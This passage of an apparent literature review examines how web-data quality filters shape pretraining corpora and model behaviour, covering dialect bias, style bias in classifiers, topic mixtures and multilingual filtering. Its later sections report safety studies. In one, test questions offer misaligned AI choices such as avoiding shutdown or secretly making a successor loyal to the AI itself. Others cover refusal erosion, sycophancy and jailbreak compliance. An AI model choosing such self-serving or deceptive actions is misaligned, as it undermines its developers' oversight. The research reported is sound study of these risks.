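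The filters missed many sentences that the annotators wanted to remove. The researchers list 139 such cases under five headings, including sexual objectification, advertisements for drugs and hate speech. That is 28% of the sample if each case was a different sentence, or 14% if the researchers counted each annotator's decision separately. Either figure is higher than the 11.5% of flagged text that the annotators would have removed, which suggests that a flag was a poor sign that a person would want a sentence removed.

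But two people can't settle what counts as harmful, and their decisions were sometimes hard to reconcile. They chose to remove one advertisement for sex work because it objectified women, and to keep another because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The researchers treat the annotation as a first pass.

Developers also have good reasons to remove some of this material. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit content in Common Crawl, even after filtering. Most of the documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" in Dodge and colleagues' small sample were offensive or sexual. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the occupation that harm filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. If much of the web's text about a group is pornography, removing it could give a model a better picture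 of that group, provided enough other text about them remains.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas and colleagues asked annotators whether texts containing African American Language were stereotyped, and whether a language model could ever appropriately write them. Texts judged stereotyped or inappropriate were less common after C4's word list was applied than before. But the annotators disagreed a great deal. Their agreement was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The published abstract accordingly says only that such texts "may be perceived as inappropriate".

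Much of this material also got past the list. The annotators judged 28.9% of the remaining texts inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyped. Many of these texts contained banned words that the list didn't match because they had unusual spellings or asterisks in place of letters. The list could therefore remove a doctor's advice about sex while letting disguised obscenities through. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists on web text, partly because people can be hateful without using any banned word.

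## Separating style from content in the quality score

Most of the filters Deas and colleagues tested gave lower scores to texts flagged as African American Language, but those texts also differed from the others in topic and length. An auditor can avoid this problem by rewriting a page in another style, keeping the information the same, and scoring both versions. If the rewrite preserves the information, any change in score comes from the presentation.

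### 100,000 pages in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz ran this test in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, using 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They had the language model Qwen 2.5 rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep every fact, add nothing new, preserve names and dates exactly, and stay within 10% of the original length. The length limit is useful because Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier can pick up on length instead of quality.

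They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two classifiers from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC project, which are named after the language models that graded their training pages.

| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages lifted over a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

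FineWeb-Edu's classifier had the smallest average rise in score, but the Nemotron classifier let fewer rewritten pages over the cut-off. At a stricter cut-off of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still let through about 1% of the rewritten pages.

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu rather than 6%. That may be the Mixtral classifier's result, mislabeled, or a different count, since the 6% covers only pages that originally scored two or lower. The 6% figure is safer to use and is still large, because FineWeb-Edu's filter normally keeps only about 9% of pages. Adding another 6% would increase the number kept by about two-thirds. The net increase would be smaller if the rewriting also pushed some pages below the cut-off, but the paper doesn't count those.

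In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer calls a chocolate and rose tea "one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had". The rewritten version has a heading about the tea's preparation, followed by the words "a user recently prepared a cup of tea". The score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which is enough to pass if the developer rounds scores to whole numbers first. A post inviting readers to reply to a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79, although the poem hardly changed. A lesson on binary code had already scored 4.17, and its score barely moved.

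Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also took 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject domains, and the rewritten versions had a higher average score in every domain. In books and literature, nearly three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median for the originals.

### What the rewriting may have improved

Some of the 0.30-point rise may be justified. The criteria in FineWeb-Edu's grading prompt include coherence and clear style, and a page with headings and complete sentences is easier to teach from than a rambling page with the same facts.

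The rewrites also changed some of the content. Qwen added a sentence to the end of the lesson on binary code, recommending it as practical and engaging. The researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting must introduce some inaccuracies and describe their figures as approximate.

Another possible cause is the position of information on the page. All three classifiers process at most 512 tokens, so a rewrite could raise a long page's score just by moving its main content closer to the top. *Edu-QuRating* avoids this problem by splitting each document into 512-token chunks and averaging their scores.

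The experiment lacks a control that would separate these causes, such as having Qwen tidy each page without changing its voice. Suppose the nurse's post on bottling peaches scores 1.4 as she wrote it, 1.6 after a tidy-up that keeps "I always use the wide jars", and 1.9 as an encyclopedia entry. Tidying would then account for 0.2 points and the impersonal register for 0.3. Rewriting Wikipedia articles as chatty posts would also be a good check, because better organization couldn't explain a fall in score.

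Separate scores like those in *Edu-QuRating* would also help. A rewrite that preserves the facts should not change the grade for factual accuracy, so a higher grade would mean the grader was counting style as accuracy.

### Errors in the graders' own judgments

A small classifier's accuracy is limited by the quality of the grades it learns from. To check those grades, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to grade 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's prompt, with three students grading each page. On average, the students graded the pages 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 did.

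Llama doesn't necessarily overrate ordinary pages by 0.77 points, because the researchers chose pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, then balanced the sample so that each of Llama's grades was equally common. High grades are rare on the web, so this sample had far more of them than a random one would, and some high grades are always too high by chance.

Selection could easily explain a good part of the difference between Llama's scores and the students'. Suppose both would average 1.2 on ordinary pages, and each extra point from Llama corresponds to only 0.7 points from the students. In a sample spread evenly from 0 to 5, Llama's average is 2.5, so the students' average would be 1.2 + 0.7 × 1.3, or 2.11. Llama would average 0.39 points higher than the students in this sample, even with no general tendency to overrate. The 0.7 is invented, so this is only a rough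 illustration.

Wettig and colleagues found more specific errors in the QuRating project. Some pages with high grades for educational value were about schools and universities but didn't teach anything. When GPT-3.5 compared two long texts, its choice tended to depend on their order, so the researchers switched to short extracts and tried both orders. They also told it to ignore a text's language, but the scores still favored English.

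Their criterion for writing style is unusually explicit about what counts as good prose. They asked the grader which text had "a more polished and beautiful writing style". To tune and check this prompt, they picked 40 examples of strong style: featured Wikipedia articles, fiction books, academic papers, famous speeches, Supreme Court decisions and two texts by Shakespeare. Their weak examples included Yelp and Amazon reviews, spam, and tables. They also ranked ten texts themselves, with F. Scott Fitzgerald first, a movie review fifth and a Reddit post seventh. An established canon does enter this filter directly, through the examples they used to judge the grader.

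Mildly favoring text with high style scores barely improved training results. Models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 45.0 on ten tasks when trained on this text, compared with 44.9 for random text and 46.7 for text chosen with an equally mild preference for educational value. Training only on the pages with the highest style scores lowered the average to 43.4.

Leaving out the style criterion doesn't stop a filter from selecting for style, though. GPT-3.5's judgments of style had a correlation of roughly 0.5 with its judgments of educational value, so a filter for one partly selects for the other. Some developers also write the preference into the prompt. Under the prompt in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), text scores higher for an academic tone with precise terminology and lower for "casual chatter with little educational value". Models trained on the resulting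 selection averaged 51.3% on the paper's benchmarks, compared with 51.4% using DCLM's classifier and 53.8% using a classifier aimed at those benchmarks.

### Which subjects and formats gain

A filter also changes the mixture of a corpus without anyone choosing the new proportions. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) measured this with WebOrganizer, a pair of classifiers that sort pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. "Format" covers a page's style, purpose and origin, so it is close to register. The researchers started with 200 billion tokens of web text, already deduplicated and filtered with basic rules, and for each quality filter selected the 30 billion tokens it scored highest.

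| Topic or format | Share before filtering | Share in FineWeb-Edu's selection | Share in DCLM's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| History | 2.3% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Food and dining | 3.6% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Fashion and beauty | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
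| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Professional nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Each filter kept about 15% of the text overall, so these shares imply that FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about 63% of the text in knowledge articles, 11% in personal blogs and less than 2% in user reviews. WebOrganizer defines a knowledge article partly by its objective and neutral style, so the filter is to some extent selecting for an impersonal voice.

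DCLM's filter, by contrast, kept about 17% of blog text and 22% of comment sections, both above its overall rate, and nearly tripled the share of creative writing. The low scores that GPT-3's filter gave to first-person writing are therefore a poor guide to how DCLM's filter scores it. Both newer filters increased the share of long-form nonfiction by professional writers but reduced the share of news, so neither favors all professional writing.

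The topic of the nurse's post would probably hurt its chances with either filter. The effect of its format is harder to predict. WebOrganizer counts recipes as tutorials, and FineWeb-Edu's filter nearly doubled the share of tutorials. But a post full of anecdotes would count as a personal blog, and the same filter cut the share of personal blogs by nearly a third.

To find out how much of each filter's benefit came from the new mixture, Wettig, Lo and colleagues imitated the mixture without using the quality scores. They gave each topic and format the same weight as the filter had, but picked the pages within each category at random. Models with about a billion parameters averaged 51.6 across nine tasks when trained on the unfiltered text, 54.2 when trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection, and 53.8 when trained on the imitation, so the mixture alone recovered 84% of the gain. For DCLM's filter,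 the model trained on the real selection averaged 55.1 and the one trained on the imitation 52.8, a recovery of only 35%.

These percentages are imprecise. FineWeb-Edu's whole gain was 2.6 points, so an error of 0.3 points in one score would change the 84% by more than ten percentage points. But the difference from DCLM is large enough to take seriously. FineWeb-Edu's filter seems to help mainly by changing the mix of page types in the training data, while DCLM's seems to depend more on which pages it selects within each type.

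The most useful kinds of pages depend on the test. The researchers trained 512 very small models on different mixtures to predict the best one for each benchmark. The best mixture for MMLU, which consists of exam questions, had more than six times the usual share of science and technology. The best mixture for HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, had nearly three times the usual share of home and hobbies and almost six times the usual share of tutorials. FineWeb-Edu's selection was more like the MMLU mixture, and the model trained on it scored higher than the unfiltered one on MMLU (34.3 to 30.3) but lower on HellaSwag (56.0 to 57.5).

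*Register Always Matters* (2025) addresses the same problem differently, by training small models on web text from one register at a time. *propella-1* (2026), a paper on labeling documents for data selection, reports that work of this kind shows choosing text by register can help or harm a model, and concludes that the type of text matters independently of quality.

### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

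Developers now use rewriting in production as well as in audits. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), the NVIDIA team behind Nemotron-CC, adopted it because filters as strict as FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's leave too little text for a training run of 15 trillion tokens. They combined several classifiers, relied less on simple rules, and had a language model rephrase web pages. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a high-quality subset of the resulting dataset scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM's data. Because the team made several changes at once, that gain doesn't show how much the rephrasing contributed.

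After a classifier scores the pages, the developer has a language model rewrite some of them in a specified style and adds the new text to the training mix. An encyclopedia entry is a common choice, but the developer can also ask for a textbook chapter or a how-to article.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that earlier projects paraphrased pages in a Wikipedia style only after filtering them, and set no explicit limits on how much the rewriter could change. Their results suggest that many more pages would pass the filter if a developer rewrote everything first.

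Even a faithful rewrite can lose the way a writer talks to readers. A model trained on the rewritten tea review can still learn how long to steep the tea, but it no longer sees how one tea drinker talks to another. The original haiku post addressed its readers directly and asked them to reply, while in the rewrite "the author" encourages readers to take part. If a developer rewrites millions of pages this way, text from very different writers will end up in much the same voice, with the rewriting model's habits added.

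An auditor needs separate retention rates for information and wording. Suppose a developer keeps 100 of 1,000 rural blog posts as written, rewrites 300 and drops 600. The model is trained on information from 40% of the posts, but on the bloggers' own wording from only 10%. A report that gave only the 40% figure would overstate how well the corpus represents rural bloggers' writing.

### Applying English standards to other languages

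FineWeb-Edu's classifier was built for English. One way developers have adapted its standard of quality to other languages is to have a language model grade pages in the new language directly. According to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), the developers of an Arabic model used Qwen 2.5 to grade the educational level of 100,000 web pages on a scale from 0 to 5. *propella-1* describes a larger project, JQL, which tested language models as judges of educational quality in 35 languages and trained small scorers to imitate them.

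Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, give the clearest account of what happens to the content. They graded 50 Romanian web pages by hand on FineWeb-Edu's scale and added 50 translated FineWeb-Edu pages with their original classifier scores. They used these 100 scores to choose Google's Gemma 3 as the grader, then had it grade more than a million Romanian pages. They trained a small classifier to predict Gemma 3's grades and kept documents that scored at least 3.5.

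They continued training an existing 7-billion-parameter model on the result. It did better than models trained further on unfiltered Romanian text or on JQL's selection. But all three benchmarks were translated from English, so the gains show that the filter helps with English-style test questions in Romanian, not how well the model knows Romania.

The same scale also favored different subjects in the two languages. Food and dining had a similar share of the unfiltered web in Romanian and English, but filtering increased it in Romanian and reduced it in English. The Romanian selection also contained much less science than the English one. A post about bottling peaches might therefore be more likely to survive filtering in Romanian than in English. It isn't clear why. Romanian food pages may be more instructive, the graders may differ, or the separate programs that labeled topics in the two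 languages may classify pages differently.

Other developers avoid grading each language from scratch. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) still relied on examples in each language and trained a separate classifier for each of 20 languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) needed no such examples. It used a language model to translate about five million pages in 100 languages into English, keeping their style and even their mistakes. FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers scored the translations, and a small network learned to predict those scores from the original text, so it could score further pages without translating them.

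Billion-parameter models trained from scratch on the top 10% of pages in each language did better than one trained on unfiltered text. Across nine benchmarks, they averaged 41.4% with the version of FineWeb-Edu's filter and 40.9% with the version of DCLM's, compared with 38.5% without filtering. The gaps were under one point for models with 8 billion parameters, but those models had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens and trained on only 63 billion more from the selections being compared. The 8-billion-parameter comparison therefore shows little about the effect of using a filter throughout pretraining.

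Sabolčec and colleagues also checked for signs that filtering by an English standard had reduced models' local knowledge. On INCLUDE, a benchmark of regional knowledge, the large model trained on text selected by FineWeb-Edu's adapted filter scored 38.2%, and the one trained on unfiltered text scored 38.0%. On CulturalBench, which tests cultural knowledge, the model with the adapted filter scored 61.6%, about the same as a model whose filter had learned from examples in each language (61.4%). A model filtered with a version of the classifier trained only on English scored lower, at 59.3%.

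The results for individual countries are too noisy to interpret. On the French questions, the score fell from 64.3% with the language-specific filter to 57.1% with the adapted one. These percentages match nine and eight correct answers out of 14, so the whole difference could be one question. The CulturalBench comparison also did not include a model given the same extra training on unfiltered text, so it can't show whether filtering itself reduced the models' cultural knowledge.

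The researchers conclude that adapting a classifier doesn't introduce cultural bias, provided that the English classifier and the model that represents the text are unbiased. The Wikipedia-style experiment gives reason to doubt that they are, at least for style. To test whether the classifier recognized quality across languages, the researchers generated encyclopedia-like text in eight languages and checked whether it scored higher than ordinary web pages. It did, but a classifier that rewarded only encyclopedic style would also have passed, so this test couldn't have detected a style bias.

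## Testing what the trained model has come to favour

FineWeb-Edu contains very little African American Language, but that doesn't show that a model trained on it judges the dialect's speakers harshly. The model might learn prejudice from mainstream pages that mock the dialect, or it might learn no view of the dialect at all. The claim that filtering changes what models value needs evidence for several links:

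- The filter changes the text that the model learns from.
- The model's own writing reflects that change.
- The change affects the model's judgments and preferences as well as its wording.
- The effect survives post-training.
- The effect is larger than the difference between two training runs on the same text, since every run involves some chance.

Audits of filters have documented how filtering changes the text. Testing the other links requires experiments on trained models, and far fewer such experiments than audits have been done.

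### How much of the corpus shows up in a model's writing

In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small classifier to identify which open corpus a passage came from. It distinguished C4 from FineWeb correctly about 87% of the time. Two machine learning researchers, who had studied examples and had unlimited time, averaged 63%, while guessing would get 50%.

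They then took three models, each trained on a different corpus (RefinedWeb, DCLM's filtered corpus or FineWeb-Edu), and had each generate text from a single opening token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched 89.15% of the generated passages to the right corpus, where guessing would get 33%. It did hardly any better on passages from the corpora themselves (89.76%).

These marks don't all come from quality filters. DCLM's developers extracted text from web pages with software that often puts blank lines between sentences, which makes the corpus easy to spot. When Mansour and Heckel stripped the formatting from C4 and FineWeb, accuracy fell from 87% to 72%.

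FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are a cleaner comparison, because FineWeb-Edu is a filtered version of FineWeb. The classifier told them apart 78% of the time. Even a perfect classifier would get only about 96%, since roughly 9% of FineWeb is also in FineWeb-Edu. So the quality filter leaves a recognizable mark on the corpus. But none of the three models had trained on plain FineWeb, so the experiment doesn't directly show that a model inherits this mark.

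Some marks of the pretraining corpus survive post-training. With only RefinedWeb and DCLM to choose between, the classifier identified the source of 97.4% of passages from the pretrained models and 89.1% of passages from versions also trained to follow instructions. Its error rate roughly quadrupled but stayed far below the 50% expected from guessing. However, the models generated these passages from a single random token, and a chatbot's answers to ordinary prompts may show less of its corpus.

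Recognizable writing doesn't show that a model has a preference. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, came closer to testing behavior by pretraining 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. Their quality filter, which Google also used for PaLM, favors text resembling Wikipedia and books. The table compares some of their C4 results with those of a model trained on all of C4.

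| Pages removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in question-answering scores | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, mild filter | 91% | +2.5% | Higher |
| Lowest quality, stricter filter | 73% | +1.2% | Higher |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% | Higher |
| Most toxic | 76% | −2.7% | Lower |

Quality filtering made the models better at answering questions but also more likely to produce toxic text. An auditor who only read the corpus would probably not have predicted the increase in toxicity, because high-quality and low-quality pages contained similar amounts of profanity. Removing the *highest*-quality pages also increased toxic output, so the cause can't simply be that filtering keeps more books, which in the Pile score high on quality and contain a lot of swearing and sex.

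Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The study's filter also predates those of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The study is still good evidence that a quality filter can change a model's behavior in ways its developers did not choose.

### From word associations to attitudes

The standard way to test a model for dialect prejudice is to change a text's dialect while keeping its meaning fixed. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues showed language models tweets in African American Language and versions of them in mainstream English, then compared the adjectives and jobs the models associated with the writers. The models linked the dialect to less prestigious jobs, although the tweets never mentioned race. Training on human feedback reduced the prejudice models expressed when Black people were named, but not the prejudice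 triggered by dialect.

That is strong evidence that finished models are biased in how they treat the dialect. It doesn't identify the cause, because the models differed in size, design and training data at the same time. A filter that removed most text in the dialect might have contributed. So might the many mainstream English pages that disparage the dialect's speakers, which a filter could easily keep.

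Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, connected attitudes to a corpus more directly. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one description, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent, and recorded how often a model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. A score of 50% means no overall preference. For each pair, they also measured how strongly the relevant words were associated in the model's own pretraining text, using pointwise mutual information, the measure Dodge and colleagues applied to C4's word list.

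Models tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly in pairs where the corpus favored it more strongly, even after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. This relationship was absent before training began but consistently significant from the 2,000th training step, when the models were still learning basic English. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, stereotype scores rose mostly in the first 7% of pretraining and then changed little, even during post-training.

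This suggests that if a filter changes how often "nurse" appears near "she", the model's associations should change too. But the correlation is across sentence pairs within one corpus, so it doesn't show how much changing the filter would change the overall score.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found a similar pattern for politics. Political stances in the training data of open models correlated strongly with the stances the models took. The correlation was already present in most of the pretrained models and persisted through post-training. However, all the datasets leaned left, so the study had no right-leaning corpus for comparison, and the correlation could have another cause.

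### Adding text on a chosen subject

Experiments can establish causes by changing one part of the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI affects how models behave when they take the role of an AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses longer and more carefully selected text.

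The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current AI's goals. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding a shutdown.

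For the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, the researchers had other language models write stories, news reports, textbook chapters and papers about AIs in similar situations. On average, each question had about 2,800 documents in which the AI behaved well and about as many in which it behaved badly. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. They added the documents showing good behaviour to one model's training text and those showing bad behaviour to another's, where they made up about 1% of the text in each case. Another model trained on text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI.

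| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and that effect carried over to questions with no matching documents. After all four models went through the same post-training, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time on article questions when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the ordinary model given the same prompt.

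After post-training, the model trained on bad examples unexpectedly behaved better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. An auditor who tested only the pretrained models would have ranked these two in the wrong order.

The researchers point out that the persistence result is limited because their post-training data taught the models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests but had little to do with an AI deceiving people or seeking power. Post-training therefore included little that opposed the added documents. The error bars cover eight versions of each prompt, not repeated training runs, but a fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be a fluke.

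Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, got a much less durable result with a different value. They took the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which had already finished pretraining, and trained it further on about 3,000 synthetic documents. The documents presented concern for animals as a normal part of competent decision-making and contained no instructions to care about them. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers.

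That comparison favors the documents, which supplied about 5.1 million relevant tokens versus 0.19 million for the answers. More importantly, the advantage disappeared after the researchers trained the model on 5,000 unrelated instruction-following examples, far fewer than commercial post-training uses.

The amount of added text may explain some of the difference between the studies. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens throughout training, roughly a thousand times as much as Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who added theirs at the end and adjusted only a small set of extra parameters. The two studies also tested different values with different kinds of question, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

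In both studies, the researchers inserted or removed text about a chosen subject rather than varying a quality filter, and the inserted text described the behavior they were testing. A quality filter is a much less direct intervention. FineWeb-Edu's reduces the share of personal blogs and increases the share of encyclopedia-like articles, few of which cover how an AI should treat its developers or how a farmer should treat a pig. The studies show that pretraining text can shape dispositions, but they don't estimate how much an ordinary filter does so.

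### The last stretch of pretraining

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that some effects of pretraining text appear only after further training. They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter model that had trained on about 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source. The sources were FineWeb-Edu, DCLM's filtered corpus, writing about how AI should behave, safety text, mathematical web pages and synthetic lessons. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

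The researchers then gave every copy the same fine-tuning on example conversations, some of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the copies were nearly indistinguishable on refusals, general ability and following instructions. Next, every copy received the same preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers and here rewarded general helpfulness. All the copies became less likely to refuse harmful requests, with the refusal rate falling by 32 percentage points in the copy with FineWeb-Edu and by 24 points in the copy with safety text.

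The order of the text mattered. The researchers trained one copy on DCLM's text and then the safety text, and another on the same texts in the opposite order. On one set of harmful requests, refusals fell by 35 points when the safety text came last and by 51 points when it came first. Developers often put their most carefully selected text near the end of pretraining, as NVIDIA did with its filtered PDFs. If late text has extra influence, an auditor should examine the filter for that stage separately.

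The protection shrank as the extra text became a smaller share of the training text. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens came after 49 billion others, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. A smaller amount of safety text had a similarly weak effect on the early model. This counts against any claim that a small amount of late text can shape a commercial model, at least for refusals. It is weaker evidence about quality filters, which act on all the web text in pretraining rather than the last 1%.

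The protected model also wasn't better at judging which requests were harmful. It refused more harmless requests too, and a separate classifier found at most a slight difference in how harmful its answers were.

### Experiments that changed the filter

Developers often do half of the experiment that would test the claim about values. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared the benchmark scores of models trained on equal amounts of text from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, but not the models' attitudes. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on school-like questions, and the DCLM model did better on common sense.

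Lu and colleagues did measure values, though they treat the result as a side check. Their "web" baseline, FineWeb-Edu, and DCLM's corpus are both heavily filtered, so two of their six model copies differed mainly in which quality filter had chosen the last 500 million training tokens. Switching from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM did not help preserve refusals during preference training.

The researchers also tested all six copies for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and for various values and personality traits. They found no stable differences. One copy looked more sycophantic than another under one scoring method and less sycophantic under a different one. These results are evidence against a large effect, but they are a weak test of the claim about filters because the filters affected only the last 1% of the training text.

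Yahia and colleagues came closest to varying a filter throughout pretraining and then measuring an attitude. They tested 25 models from *DataDecide* (2025), a collection of open models whose developers varied the pretraining text and kept the other settings the same. The largest models in the collection have a billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Some of the 25 "data recipes" differ only in their quality filter.

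In two cases, the recipe kept only the 10% of a corpus that a classifier like DCLM's scored highest. The table shows how the stereotype scores changed on the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet tests.

| Corpus before this filter | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb plus other Common Crawl text | +3.70 points | +2.00 points |
| DCLM's corpus, already filtered once | −1.85 points | +1.00 points |

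The researchers conclude that the effect of filtering depends on the corpus. The effect might also be mostly noise. In a separate check, they tested ten smaller models trained on the same text with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting values and the order of its training text. The models' scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet.

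The difference between two single runs varies √2 times as much as either run does. Two models trained on identical text would therefore typically differ by about 1.7 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.2 on StereoSet. Only the 3.70-point change is more than twice the typical difference for its benchmark, and a few gaps of that size among 25 recipes would be unsurprising by chance. The noise in the larger models could be somewhat different, since the seed check used models less than half their size.

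Comparisons of data mixtures have the same problem. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on Dolma, on DCLM's corpus, and on three mixtures of the two. As DCLM's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, the StereoSet scores were 61.0, 61.8, 61.4, 63.5 and 61.9. The standard deviation of these scores is about 0.95, barely more than the 0.84 between models trained with the same recipe. Two quite different filtering pipelines produced models with nearly the same overall level of stereotyping.

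An overall score can hide larger effects on particular groups, but those effects are even harder to measure. The score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points between seeds, compared with 4 points for CrowS-Pairs as a whole.

The clearest sign that pretraining text affects behavior after identical post-training comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). It applied the same safety training to models from all 25 *DataDecide* recipes, with three pretraining runs per recipe. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in how often models complied with harmful requests, the pretraining run for 32%, and the random order of the post-training examples for 19%.

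The 49% is imprecise, with a margin of error from 12% to 70%. The recipes also differ in their sources and in how they remove duplicates, so only part of that share could be due to quality filters. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that all pretrained models behave the same after identical post-training.

### The case that post-training dominates

The opposing view is that pretraining gives a model a wide range of possible behaviors, and post-training determines which ones people see. If so, a filter's influence on values would hardly matter, because post-training would overwrite it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for this view.

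They started with American survey questions that majorities of two groups answered differently, such as 200 on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed. They reworded each question many times and built 11 sets of training examples, in which the share of one group's answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained three pretrained models from different developers on these sets.

When a training set leaned towards one party's answers, the model trained on it leaned further the same way, at least on questions the training had covered. On other questions, the models moved in the same direction but less far. The post-training method affected how much the models exaggerated the lean more than the choice of pretrained model did, although the three pretrained models had learned from different text.

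In Liu and colleagues' study, the imbalance that grew was in the *post-training* examples. They didn't show that post-training exaggerates an imbalance left over from pretraining, such as one created by a filter.

They also tested how easily a preference could be removed. Their first round of fine-tuning produced 11 models that agreed with Democrats on 0% to 99% of the questions where a model's answer matched one party's. A second round on a roughly balanced set brought all of them back to the middle. Preference training on a balanced set changed their leans little, and reversing a strong lean this way required a set in which the other party's answers were a clear majority.

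Other studies in this section found similar results. The compassion for animals faded after 5,000 unrelated examples. Longpre and colleagues found that models did worse when their training text came from a different year than the test questions. A one-year mismatch in fine-tuning text lowered performance by about 2.8 points on average. The effect of the same mismatch in pretraining text persisted, but it was about a seventh as large, at about 0.4 points.

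These results are consistent with the evidence for persistence if post-training mainly affects the behavior its examples cover. The survey examples taught the models which answers to give. The stereotype scores barely moved during post-training, probably because ordinary example conversations contain little about stereotypes such as the claim that Italians are lazy. Tice and colleagues found that their effect persisted when the post-training examples covered other kinds of safety.

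If that's right, filters should affect some dispositions much more than others. Every example conversation in post-training is written in some style, so a model's usual register probably comes more from post-training than from the filter. The filter is more likely to have a lasting effect on the model's attitudes to a dialect, because few post-training examples are likely to address them. No existing experiment has tested this prediction.

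Liu and colleagues also report that when they used a model with a learned political preference to write training text for other models, those models picked up the preference even though the text contained no explicit opinion questions. Text can apparently carry a preference without stating it, which would have to be true for a filter to shape values through style and subject matter. But text from a single slanted model may carry a preference far more consistently than pages by millions of people.

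### A matched experiment

A direct test would draw equal amounts of training text from one pool in several ways. The pool has to be large enough that even the strictest filter leaves enough text to train on without repeating pages. Otherwise the experiment could not separate the effect of the filter from the effect of repetition.

| Training text | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the pool | Baseline |
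| Top 10% by DCLM's classifier | Effect of a filter that favors answers and explanations |
| Top 10% by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Effect of a filter that favors school-like material |
| Random pages in the proportions of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects | Effect of subject matter and page type alone |
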